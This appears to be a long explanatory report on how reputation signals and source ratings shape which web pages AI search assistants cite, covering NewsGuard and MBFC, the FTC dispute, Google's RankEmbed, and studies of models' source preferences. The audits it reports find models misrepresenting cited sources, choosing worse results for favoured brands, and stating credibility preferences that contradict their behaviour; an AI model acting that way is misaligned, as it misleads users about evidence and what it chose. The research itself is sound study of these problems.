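| Does not repeatedly publish false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
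| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge and discloses conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives information about them | 5 |

The first five criteria concern what a site publishes and make up 75 points. The other four concern openness about the people and money behind it. The score does not measure the share of a site's claims that are true. A site could repeatedly publish falsehoods, meet every other criterion and still score 78. This is unlikely, because such a site will usually also fail on responsible reporting, which would lower its score to 60. NewsGuard advises readers to be cautious with sites that score below 60.

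Readers can sometimes use the weights to work out which criteria a site failed from its score. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reports that One America News Network, a conservative American broadcaster, received 22.5 out of 100. The network must have failed the two most heavily weighted criteria, worth 22 and 18 points, because no combination that includes either one adds up to 22.5.

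MBFC, a smaller operation founded in 2015 by Dave Van Zandt, gives each outlet two ratings. The first places the outlet on a left-right scale, based on its economic and social positions and the balance of its reporting and editorials. The scale follows American politics, so a party newspaper that seems moderate in Europe can be rated well to the left. The second rating is for factual reporting. Failed fact checks account for 40% of it, sourcing and transparency for 25% each, and one-sidedness or omission for 10%.

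MBFC rates bias and factual reporting separately, so it can describe an outlet as strongly partisan but factually sound. However, one-sidedness also counts towards the factual rating. Fact-checkers choose prominent and suspicious claims, so an outlet that few people read may have a clean record only because nobody has checked it.

| | Google's quality raters | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
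| What they rate | Individual pages, with research into the site and writer | Whole news sites and other news sources | Whole outlets |
| Who rates | People hired to represent users in their own region | Trained journalists, with review by editors | Van Zandt and a small team |
| How often | When a page appears in a task; most pages never do | At intervals, with updates when practices change | When the team revisits an outlet; each entry shows a date |
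| What the rated party can do | Nothing, since Google does not publish the grades | Comment before publication, or change its practices and ask for a new rating | Write in to request a correction or review |

NewsGuard gives the sites it rates the most influence over their scores. Its analysts contact a site before failing it on any criterion, and some publishers have added corrections policies or disclosed their owners to gain points. These changes help readers, but disclosure points are the quickest to gain, and they can raise a site's score without making its articles more accurate.

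### How far domain raters agree

Different organisations tend to rate news domains similarly, which suggests that the ratings don't mostly reflect the opinions of whoever produced them. *High Level of Correspondence across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into a single rating for 11,520 domains. *Twitter and Facebook Posts about COVID-19 Are Less Likely to Spread Misinformation Compared to Other Health Topics* (Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard and MBFC scores, which means that each set accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the other.

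That is strong agreement for two organisations with different staff and methods. But agreement is much easier on a list that runs from international news agencies to invented news sites than among ordinary newspapers of middling quality. The two sets of ratings can correlate highly over the whole list even if the organisations often disagree about sites in the middle, where a user most needs help.

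Agreement among raters is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the raters draw on some of the same fact checks and share professional standards for good journalism, such as corrections, named authors and a separation of news from opinion. If those standards are a poor guide to some kinds of outlet, all the raters may misjudge those outlets in the same way. None of these comparisons tests individual claims, which *Knowledge-Based Trust* attempted to do.

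### The charge of political slant

Conservative critics say that the shared idea of good journalism is slanted. Newsmax and One America News Network, which President Donald Trump favours, both have low NewsGuard scores. Andrew Ferguson, who was soon to chair the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection regulator, wrote in late 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. He also accused it of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*).

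NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low scores. FIRE, the free speech organisation that represents NewsGuard in court, adds that some of the conservative sites seeking government action against the ratings had scored lower than their conservative competitors. This is evidence against a blanket penalty for conservative views, but it comes from NewsGuard's own lawyers and would not rule out a smaller bias against all conservative sites.

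Comparing average scores for left-wing and right-wing outlets cannot show whether expert raters are politically biased, because the outlets may differ in how often they publish falsehoods. A better test is to replace the experts with people unlikely to share the suspected bias. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues did this in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (2024) and found that Twitter users who had posted pro-Trump hashtags in 2020 shared links to lower-quality news sites than users who had posted pro-Biden ones. The difference remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did.

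So expert bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between left and right, but the result does not show that any particular NewsGuard score is fair. Analysts must judge whether a site gathers information "responsibly", a criterion worth 18 points, and their politics could easily affect that judgment.

A different complaint about MBFC is that its method is not rigorous enough to measure bias at all. In the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2018, Tamar Wilner described it as one of several amateur attempts to do so. MBFC's strong correlation with NewsGuard partly answers this complaint, but only for the factual ratings. The correlation does not show whether MBFC places outlets correctly between left and right.

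The dispute over NewsGuard reached the courts in 2026. In May 2025 the FTC had demanded documents covering nearly all of NewsGuard's work since 2018, including its methods, its communications and the names of the outlets it had rated. The FTC's lawyer said the demand was part of a wider investigation into whether companies had colluded to withhold advertising from "disfavored media", according to Courthouse News. NewsGuard argued that its share of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites was below 0.1%, far too small to justify such an investigation. It handed over more than 41,000 pages, and its lawyer told the court that doing so had cost over 30% of its total revenue.

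The FTC also acted against NewsGuard's customers. It approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic with a condition that effectively barred the new company from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, claiming that the FTC was punishing it for constitutionally protected speech.

In April the FTC withdrew its demand for documents. It told the court it no longer needed them because it had settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the settlement stops these companies from steering advertisers' money according to views on "the veracity of news reporting" or on journalistic standards, unless an advertiser explicitly asks for it. NewsGuard responded that the settlement had made matters worse, since the FTC had now cut it off from most of the large agencies that might buy its ratings.

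Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but she left NewsGuard free to apply again. NewsGuard appealed immediately and in May asked the appeals court to expedite the case (Perlman, 2026, *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked*). An appeals panel has since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm it suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The appeal appears to be undecided. No court has ruled on whether NewsGuard's ratings are politically biased, and the restrictions on the advertising companies remain in place.

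## Which of these signals reach the model

Chatbots differ in how closely they follow search engine rankings, and therefore in how much PageRank, rater labels and Q* affect what they read. Microsoft's Copilot follows the rankings fairly closely, while ChatGPT follows them only loosely. Google's Gemini falls somewhere in between, because the search service behind it seems to pick up reputation mostly through the training of a single ranking model.

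### FastSearch and RankEmbed

Google's ordinary search combines more than 100 raw signals into one score per page, according to notes of Pandu Nayak's interview filed by the U.S. Department of Justice. A Google witness told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that FastSearch, which grounds Gemini, retrieves fewer documents to save time and gives worse results than the full search. FastSearch relies on signals from RankEmbed, and the court's ruling, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, describes it as "derived primarily from the RankEmbed model".

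RankEmbed is a dual encoder, with one encoder for queries and another for pages. The lists of numbers that they produce are vectors. Texts with related meanings get similar vectors, even if they share few words. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results:

score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Real vectors are much longer, but three invented numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question about drinking water with meals has the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). If Mayo Clinic's page has the vector (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), it scores 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.03, or 0.95. If Sabherwal's column has the vector (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), it scores 0.94. A search engine can compute the page vectors in advance, which makes this method very fast.

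The calculation does not look up anyone's reputation. Reputation can still affect the vectors, because Google trained RankEmbed on search logs and on scores from human raters. Google has not published the training procedure. A common method for models of this kind takes a query, a page that people preferred (p⁺) and a page that they did not (p⁻), and adjusts the encoders to reduce this quantity:

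loss = log(1 + e^(−(q·p⁺ − q·p⁻)))

The loss falls as the preferred page outscores the other by a wider margin. If raters kept preferring hospital pages on medical questions, training would move the vectors of those pages closer to the vectors of medical queries. Mayo Clinic's vector might become (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), which scores 1.08. Other hospital pages would also score higher, although the model would not store a trust score for any of them.

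Clicks can also reflect reputation more indirectly, because users can only click on pages that Google shows them, and they click more on those near the top. Nayak recalled an early signal that compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it. Google found that the link's position biased the result, and an engineer developed a version that corrected for this. The logs used to train RankEmbed come from rankings that PageRank and Q* helped produce, so without a full correction, the model would also learn to favor, to some extent, pages that score well on those signals.

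It is unclear whether FastSearch also uses PageRank or Q* directly. A search specialist quoted by Search Engine Journal thinks links play no part in grounding, because it works by similarity of meaning. He also suspects that Google skips many spam and quality signals to save time, which would explain why early AI-written summaries in Google's results cited some spammy sites. That is a reasonable guess, but according to Nayak's interview notes, RankEmbed considers unnamed "other signals" besides meaning. The word "primarily" in the ruling also allows for other signals.

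The evidence also conflicts on how well RankEmbed handles rare queries. According to the interview notes, it can perform poorly on them, while the court found that it had particularly helped Google answer them. Both could be true if RankEmbed helps as one of many signals in the full search but makes more mistakes when the results depend mainly on it. In that case, Gemini would get its weakest results on unusual questions, where a user is least likely to notice a bad source.

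All this describes Google's systems in early 2025. Nayak said then that Google was fundamentally rethinking its search technology and giving language models a larger role, so FastSearch may have changed considerably since.

### Who supplies each assistant's search results

Google's signals can reach an assistant directly only if Google supplies the assistant's search results. The court's ruling, which draws on testimony from the 2025 hearing, gives the fullest public account of these arrangements.

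| Assistant | Source of search results in 2025 | What the ruling does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's FastSearch, plus parts of its database of facts, the Knowledge Graph | Whether PageRank or Q* has a direct effect |
| Copilot | Microsoft's Bing, for some queries | Which reputation signals Bing uses |
| Meta AI | A Google search service | How closely its results match ordinary Google results |
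| ChatGPT | Outside search providers, while OpenAI built its own index | How much each contributes |
| Perplexity | A search step that finds pages, extracts snippets and ranks them | Whose index it searches |
| Claude, Grok and DeepSeek | No supplier named | The supplier and its signals |

Copilot best supports the common assumption, because a Microsoft witness testified that Bing's ranking determines the order of Copilot's citations. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership to ground its answers, but Google declined. OpenAI then started building its own index because it was unhappy with the quality of its outside providers. Any of these companies may have changed its arrangements since the hearing.

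The remedies in the case could spread Google's influence further. The court ordered Google to share the search logs behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice, and to offer them its search results on largely ordinary commercial terms. Google does not have to share the raters' scores or the RankEmbed model. A competitor that trained on these logs would learn from Google users' clicks but not from the raters' judgments. The final judgment came on 5 December 2025 and set a six-year framework, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

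### How far citations overlap with search results

Researchers outside these companies cannot see the ranking signals, but they can check whether assistants cite the pages that rank highly on Google. Most studies that do this examine AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above its ordinary search results.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources in AI Overviews with Google's top 100 results for 4,706 queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an overview. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) measured how many of Google's top five results for medical questions were also cited in the overview.

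For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, 20 times each. They then looked for the cited websites in up to five pages of Google results.

| Study | System | What the researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews | Cited domains in Google's top 10 | 47% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews | Cited domains in Google's top 100 | 73% |
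| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | AI Overviews | Cited domains in Google's top 10 | 48% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | AI Overviews | Cited domains on Google's first page | 70% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | AI Overviews | Google's top five pages that the overview also cited | 44% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.3 | Cited websites in up to five pages of Google results | 26% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.5 | Cited websites in up to five pages of Google results | 23% |

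Both comparisons of AI Overviews with the top ten search results found that about half the cited domains appear in those results, although the researchers used different queries and worked six months apart. Google's reputation signals could still have influenced the choice of the rest, because Gemini can write several queries for one question, and a page outside the top 100 for the user's wording might rank first for one of those.

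Google's AI Overviews seem to apply some kind of quality selection to pages from further down the search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* scored domains from 0 to 1 with the combined expert rating that Lin, Lasser and colleagues compiled. Cited domains that were missing from the first page of results averaged 0.757, slightly above the 0.724 for those that appeared there. Only 3% of the missing domains were social media or similar sites, compared with 19% of those on the first page.

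The selection looks less reassuring on medical questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* found that commercial health publishers appeared more often in AI Overviews' citations than in Google's top five results, while academic health systems and government health services appeared less often. For the water question, a similar shift would make the model less likely to cite Mayo Clinic.

ChatGPT's low figures partly reflect the way Jiang and colleagues made the comparison. They combined the citations from all 20 runs, and ChatGPT retrieves different pages each time. More than 40% of the pages it found for a question appeared in only one run. In the runs of versions 5.3 and 5.5 where the researchers could see its queries, ChatGPT also rewrote every question before searching. For about two thirds of the Chinese questions, it searched only in English. Google's results for the original question would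 not closely match the results of those searches, whatever signals OpenAI uses.

OpenAI's own search service for developers found only 38% of the websites that ChatGPT cited, even with 20 runs per question. That makes 38% a fairer baseline than 100% for Google's 23 to 26%.

Comparing the most-cited sites across many questions avoids some of these problems and still shows the gap. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found a 68% overlap between the 100 domains that AI Overviews cited most and the 100 most common in ordinary Google results. OpenAI's search model overlapped by only about 25% with either. It took almost none of its citations from social media and 27% from encyclopedias and other reference sites, compared with about 10% for each Google system. OpenAI's search model therefore favours sources with editors, but this result does not show whether the preference comes from the search index, the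 ranker or the model itself.

Even the order of ChatGPT's own search results has only a modest effect on what it cites. Jiang and colleagues found that a cited page ranked above an uncited one 56% of the time in version 5.3 and 62% in version 5.5, compared with 50% by chance. Version 5.5 still cited 19% of the pages below fifteenth place.

Assistants also differ in which sources they cite, especially across languages. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), over 90% of the domains cited by the Chinese assistants Qwen and Wenxin had Chinese titles, while about three quarters of those cited by ChatGPT, Google's AI and Grok had English titles. Most assistants cited many domains that the others rarely or never used, so a publisher can be prominent in one assistant's results and nearly absent from another's.

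### Citations that change while rankings hold

In November 2026, Crowe reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. The 90% figure is for the worst-hit publisher, not a typical one. Still, a drop that large suggests that a good Google ranking doesn't secure a place in ChatGPT's answers.

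The drop does not prove that ChatGPT now gives less weight to these publishers. OpenAI might have changed its index, its ranker, its agreements with publishers or how often the model searches. A model update can also make a large difference. Jiang and colleagues found that the average number of queries per answer fell from 2.4 in ChatGPT 5.2 to 1.1 in ChatGPT 5.3, and the number of main pages retrieved fell from 39 to 19. The comparison is rough because they tested version 5.2 on fewer questions, but a publisher could lose many citations this way even if the model gave it as much weight as before.

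Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reported that government health, research and regulator sites had climbed ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites had fallen. In the same data, from the marketing software firm Ahrefs, most answers to free users who had not logged in involved no search, so no search signals reached the model as it wrote them.

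AI citations are less stable than search rankings, even without a deliberate change. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries about two months later, 45% of Google's ordinary links appeared in both rounds, compared with 18% of the links in AI Overviews.

### Audits of the cited sources

Overlap with Google would matter less if assistants found equally reliable sources by other means. Several research teams have therefore graded the sources themselves.

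Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They gave each assistant six prompts per claim, three from the point of view of someone checking the claim and three from that of someone who believed it. They used the assistants' public websites with search switched on, and graded the cited domains mainly by their MBFC ratings.

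| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per answer | Answers citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

The remaining sources had mixed ratings. All four assistants mostly avoided non-credible sites, but the two OpenAI models cited so many pages that about one answer in seven included a disinformation source. Believing the claim made little difference overall. The share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% for GPT-4o and barely changed for Perplexity.

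These figures probably overstate how well the assistants perform. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, so there were good pages to find, and 16 to 35% of the citations were to fact-checking sites. The water question would be a harder test, because most of the relevant pages are ordinary health advice.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied more ordinary questions and got much worse results. They asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask one another for expert help. They collected the cited pages and had a language model judge 761,495 citations. On a sample, its judgments agreed well with human annotators' judgments.

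The researchers graded each source by whether its type suited the subject. A personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They also checked whether the answer reported the source faithfully. Of the citations, 27.1% were to unsuitable sources, and 30.6% distorted the source or had no basis in it. Between 71% and 96% of answers, depending on the model, had at least one citation with a serious fault.

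Models that chose suitable sources did not always represent them accurately. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42%. Claude Haiku used unsuitable sources more often, at 30%, but misrepresented its sources less often, at 12%. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader could not tell from the conclusion alone which answers had better evidence. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

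Each audit's results depend on its rating system. GPT-5 had the lowest share of credible sources in the first audit and few unsuitable ones in the second. The audits used different questions and means of access, but they also defined a good source differently. An audit based on MBFC rates each page by its outlet's record, and Vykopal and colleagues left out sites without a rating. Seo and colleagues used a system that grades types of publication, so a doctor's blog would get a lower grade even if it were accurate.

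The search results used for comparison can affect the findings as much as the credibility rating does. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found that AI Overviews cited more sources that MBFC rates as low-credibility than ordinary search did. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found the opposite, with average credibility scores of 0.73 for the overviews and 0.61 for everything on Google's first page. The overviews still scored higher under MBFC's factual ratings, but not under another rating system.

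The first pages of search results contained about 32 links each, half of them to social media and similar sites. AI Overviews look better than the whole page, but they scored slightly worse than the top three results, which people are most likely to read (0.736 versus 0.753).

Audit results also depend on how researchers reach the model. Many use an API, the connection developers use, because it is easier to automate than a public website. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent the same mental health questions both ways. ChatGPT's website gave 22 citations per answer and drew on 641 domains in English, while the OpenAI model reached through the API gave 3.8 citations and drew on 21 domains. Google's two versions were much more alike. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a chat interface and an API shared only about 3% of their cited pages on questions designed to test for social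 bias.

This weakens one of the main conclusions of *Verified Misguidance*, which relied on APIs. Seo and colleagues found that the company behind a model accounted for 96% of the variation in source suitability, and inferred that search infrastructure matters more than the model. But companies also train their models differently, and the study covered an average of two models per company, too few to separate the effects of training from those of search.

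A comparison within one company suggests that the model does matter. Vykopal and colleagues found that 86% of GPT-5's sources were credible when it used its slower "thinking" mode and 70% when it did not. The overall figure of 71% implies that only about a tenth of the answers used thinking mode, so credible sources may have been easier to find for the questions that triggered it.

A reasoning model also searches differently. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5.4 in thinking mode made almost 12 searches per answer. A quarter of its first-round queries used the "site:" command, which limits a search to one website, and the share rose to 55% in later rounds. In those searches, the model chooses the website and the search engine only ranks the pages within it.

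## The model's own preferences among sources

A source preference is a tendency to side with one source over another when the content is otherwise equal. Researchers measure it by changing the name attached to the same content and checking whether the model's choice changes. A model can also choose a source before seeing any pages, by adding "site:" and the name of a website to its query. It can do this because its training text mentioned many institutions and publications, some with far more respect than others. The same training affects how the model reads search results.

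### What a model knows from a web address

Models can rate the authority of websites fairly well from domain names alone. For AuthorityBench, Yao and colleagues gave five models that anyone can download only the domain names of websites, drawn from a set of 10,000, and asked them to score each site's authority from 0 to 9. The researchers compared the scores with the rounded PageRank that Google used to show in its toolbar. Each model's best rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The largest model had the highest correlation.

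Showing the models text from the websites usually made their scores worse. When Llama-3-8B scored ten domains at once, adding page text cut the correlation from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues suspect that long, mixed text draws the model's attention to style. But text did help when two websites had nearly the same PageRank. Qwen3-14B picked the higher-ranked one 84% of the time with text and 52% without.

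These results measure agreement with link standing rather than with the truth, so a model would get credit for giving a popular gossip site a high score. The filtering experiment, in which models answered more accurately after discarding the pages with the lowest-scored sources, is a better test of whether the scores are useful. Qwen3-14B answered 70 of the 120 questions correctly with all ten pages, and 92 with only the page whose source it scored highest. Keeping only the page it judged most useful for answering gave 72 correct answers, and keeping only the most relevant page gave 62. Filtering by source beat both alternatives for all five models, whether they kept one, three or five pages. A model's impression of a website was therefore informative about accuracy, at least on subjects prone to misinformation.

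### A ranking of invented sources

A model that favors Mayo Clinic might be responding to that name or to hospitals in general. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the two by inventing the sources and the facts. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, each described in a table. They then changed one entry at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of tables that conflicted on a single fact. Both versions were equally plausible, and no model could have learned the answer in training.

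The researchers then attributed the tables to four types of source. Names for government agencies and newspapers combined an invented place with a phrase such as "Civil Registry of" or "The Herald". Private individuals had common American names, and social media users had random words followed by four digits. Thirteen open models, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two conflicting answers. The researchers presented every pair in both orders because models often favour whatever comes first or last.

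The measure of source preference is the change in an answer's probability once the sources have names:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is the probability the model assigns to the answer in table A. Suppose this is 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.62 when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user. SP is then 0.12, or 12 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any leaning towards A that the model had for other reasons. Schuster and colleagues averaged SP over all the pairs.

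Across the 13 models, government sources ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

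When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models still produced the same ranking, so it did not depend on forcing a choice. Most of the models gave that option little probability, even though there is no basis for choosing between two equally plausible tables without sources.

Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked all 13 models about 15 contrasts between sources, for 195 comparisons in total. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the model clearly favoured one source when asked and the other when it had to settle a conflict.

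### How repetition reverses the ranking

Repeating a claim was enough to overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues paired a table from a government agency with a conflicting version supported by social media users, and presented the users' support in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
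| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

With two tables, all the models favoured the social media version, even when both tables came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the government version. Repeated text influenced them much more than the number of people behind it. A careful reader would give more weight to the number of people, because a second independent witness adds evidence and repetition by the same witness doesn't. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

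Repeated text is common on the web. A model that retrieved all three medical websites carrying Mayo Clinic's text might give its answer extra weight just because it is repeated. Here the effect would favour conventional medicine, but a mistaken column copied across several sites could gain weight in the same way. Real pages are longer and more varied than these tables, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

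The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. These instructions weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, worked much better. Schuster and colleagues tried it on Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. They kept one copy unchanged as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to reduce this quantity:

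L = 0.2 · D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first term preserves the model's original preferences. The second term trains the student to answer a question that comes with a repeated table the same way the teacher answers it without one.

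Suppose the teacher gives the government's version a probability of 0.7. The student also gives it 0.7 at first, but only 0.4 after the other table appears twice. The first term is zero. In the second, D is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18, so L is about 0.15. Training reduces L by moving the student's 0.4 towards 0.7.

The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The researchers prompted the fine-tuned model to consider credibility. When a government table competed with a table that had no source, the repetition effect fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the competing table came from a social media user, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

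The success with new types of source suggests that the model learned something general about repetition. However, this result comes from one small model reading tidy tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in their experiment, and they do not know whether their method would work on more realistic documents.

### Well-known brands and real searches

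Real brand names affect models' choices too. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six providers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave each model two news stories with the same meaning but from different named outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. A model without source preferences would pick each outlet about half the time. They ran similar tests with research papers and products. The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources were best.

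Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. This fits Patrick Wilson's observation that authority is limited to particular subjects. Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was listed by name, but 53% when it was listed by its X handle, apparently because the model did not recognize that they were the same source. Some models also responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, although both give the same information.

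Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested models on real web searches. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. For each search, the model received up to ten results and selected the ones it would offer the user. A separate language model, which could not see where the results came from, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and rotated the lists so that every result appeared in every position.

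Each website had faced a different set of competitors, so Song and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which works out ratings from many paired contests, much like the rating of chess players. They converted each website's rating β into a preference score τ:

τ = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1 + ν · e^(β/2))

An average website has a β of zero and therefore a τ of zero. The value ν allows for ties, in which the model selects both results or neither. If β is 0.5 and ν is 2, τ is about 0.12, so the model selects that website's results 12 percentage points more often than an average website's.

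All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others. The researchers examined the four most common websites in each category, which gave 144 combinations of model and website. In 110 of these, the model clearly preferred or avoided the website, with a median score of +15 points for preferred websites and −18 for avoided ones. Ten models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided its competitor Expedia.

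Such preferences can leave users with worse results. Song and colleagues also compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other did, plus one more. They counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two.

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | How often the model chose the worse one (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
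| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

This comparison cannot show that the website's name caused the choice, because the results may have differed in ways that a list of requirements did not cover. Two further experiments isolated the name. Hiding web addresses and source names moved the scores of preferred and avoided websites only about 6 points closer to zero on average, which suggests that part of the measured preference came from other differences between the results. Swapping the names while keeping the text fixed had a larger effect. GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 points more often when it carried a preferred website's name instead of an avoided one's. The difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for papers. Llama-4-Maverick showed a difference of 65 points for products.

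### Where the preferences come from and what reduces them

A model does not simply favour the names it has seen most often. Khan and colleagues counted how often news outlets appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared with the phrase more often than CNN or the BBC but ranked below both in the models' preferences. Later training also affects these preferences. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's reasoning had markedly different preferences from Meta's version, although both began as the same model.

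Song and colleagues showed how such training can create a preference by accident. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with the name of an invented shop. In one version, the better product came from a particular shop 80% of the time. When the researchers offered equally good products after training, the models chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time, compared with about half before. The training had rewarded only choosing the better product, but the models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut.

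The same method can remove a preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over other real shops 54 to 63% of the time. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50 to 52% of the time.

Most users and developers cannot retrain a model, so they have to rely on prompts and the information they supply. The two studies tested several approaches.

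| Study | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Telling models not to favour any news source | Little change, and sometimes a stronger preference |
| Khan and colleagues | Telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price when choosing an Amazon seller | Cheapest offer chosen 70% of the time, up from 48% |
| Song and colleagues | Saying that a shop's web address has nothing to do with price | Preferred shop chosen about as often as before |
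| Song and colleagues | Saying that the avoided shop is usually cheap | Preferred shop chosen 7 to 23 points less often |
| Song and colleagues | Adding the same missing price to both products | Preferred shop chosen 3 to 28 points less often |

Adding the missing price is the most attractive of these remedies because it gives the model evidence it lacked. Without a price, some models inferred that a familiar shop would probably be cheap. Telling the model that the other shop is cheap also worked, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false. An instruction to be unbiased, alone, gives the model nothing else to base its choice on.

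### Political slant in citations

For news, models' preferences among outlets also have a political direction. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, wrote 1,340 questions about events of 2024. They paired each question with one article from the left and one from the right, as rated by AllSides, a website that labels the political leanings of news. Five models answered the questions with citations, and the researchers calculated a Citation Preference Index:

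CPI = 100 × (L − R)/(L + R)

L and R are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. All five models leaned modestly left, with scores from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o scored 9.2. A score of 10.6 means that about 55% of the citations went to left-leaning articles and 45% to right-leaning ones.

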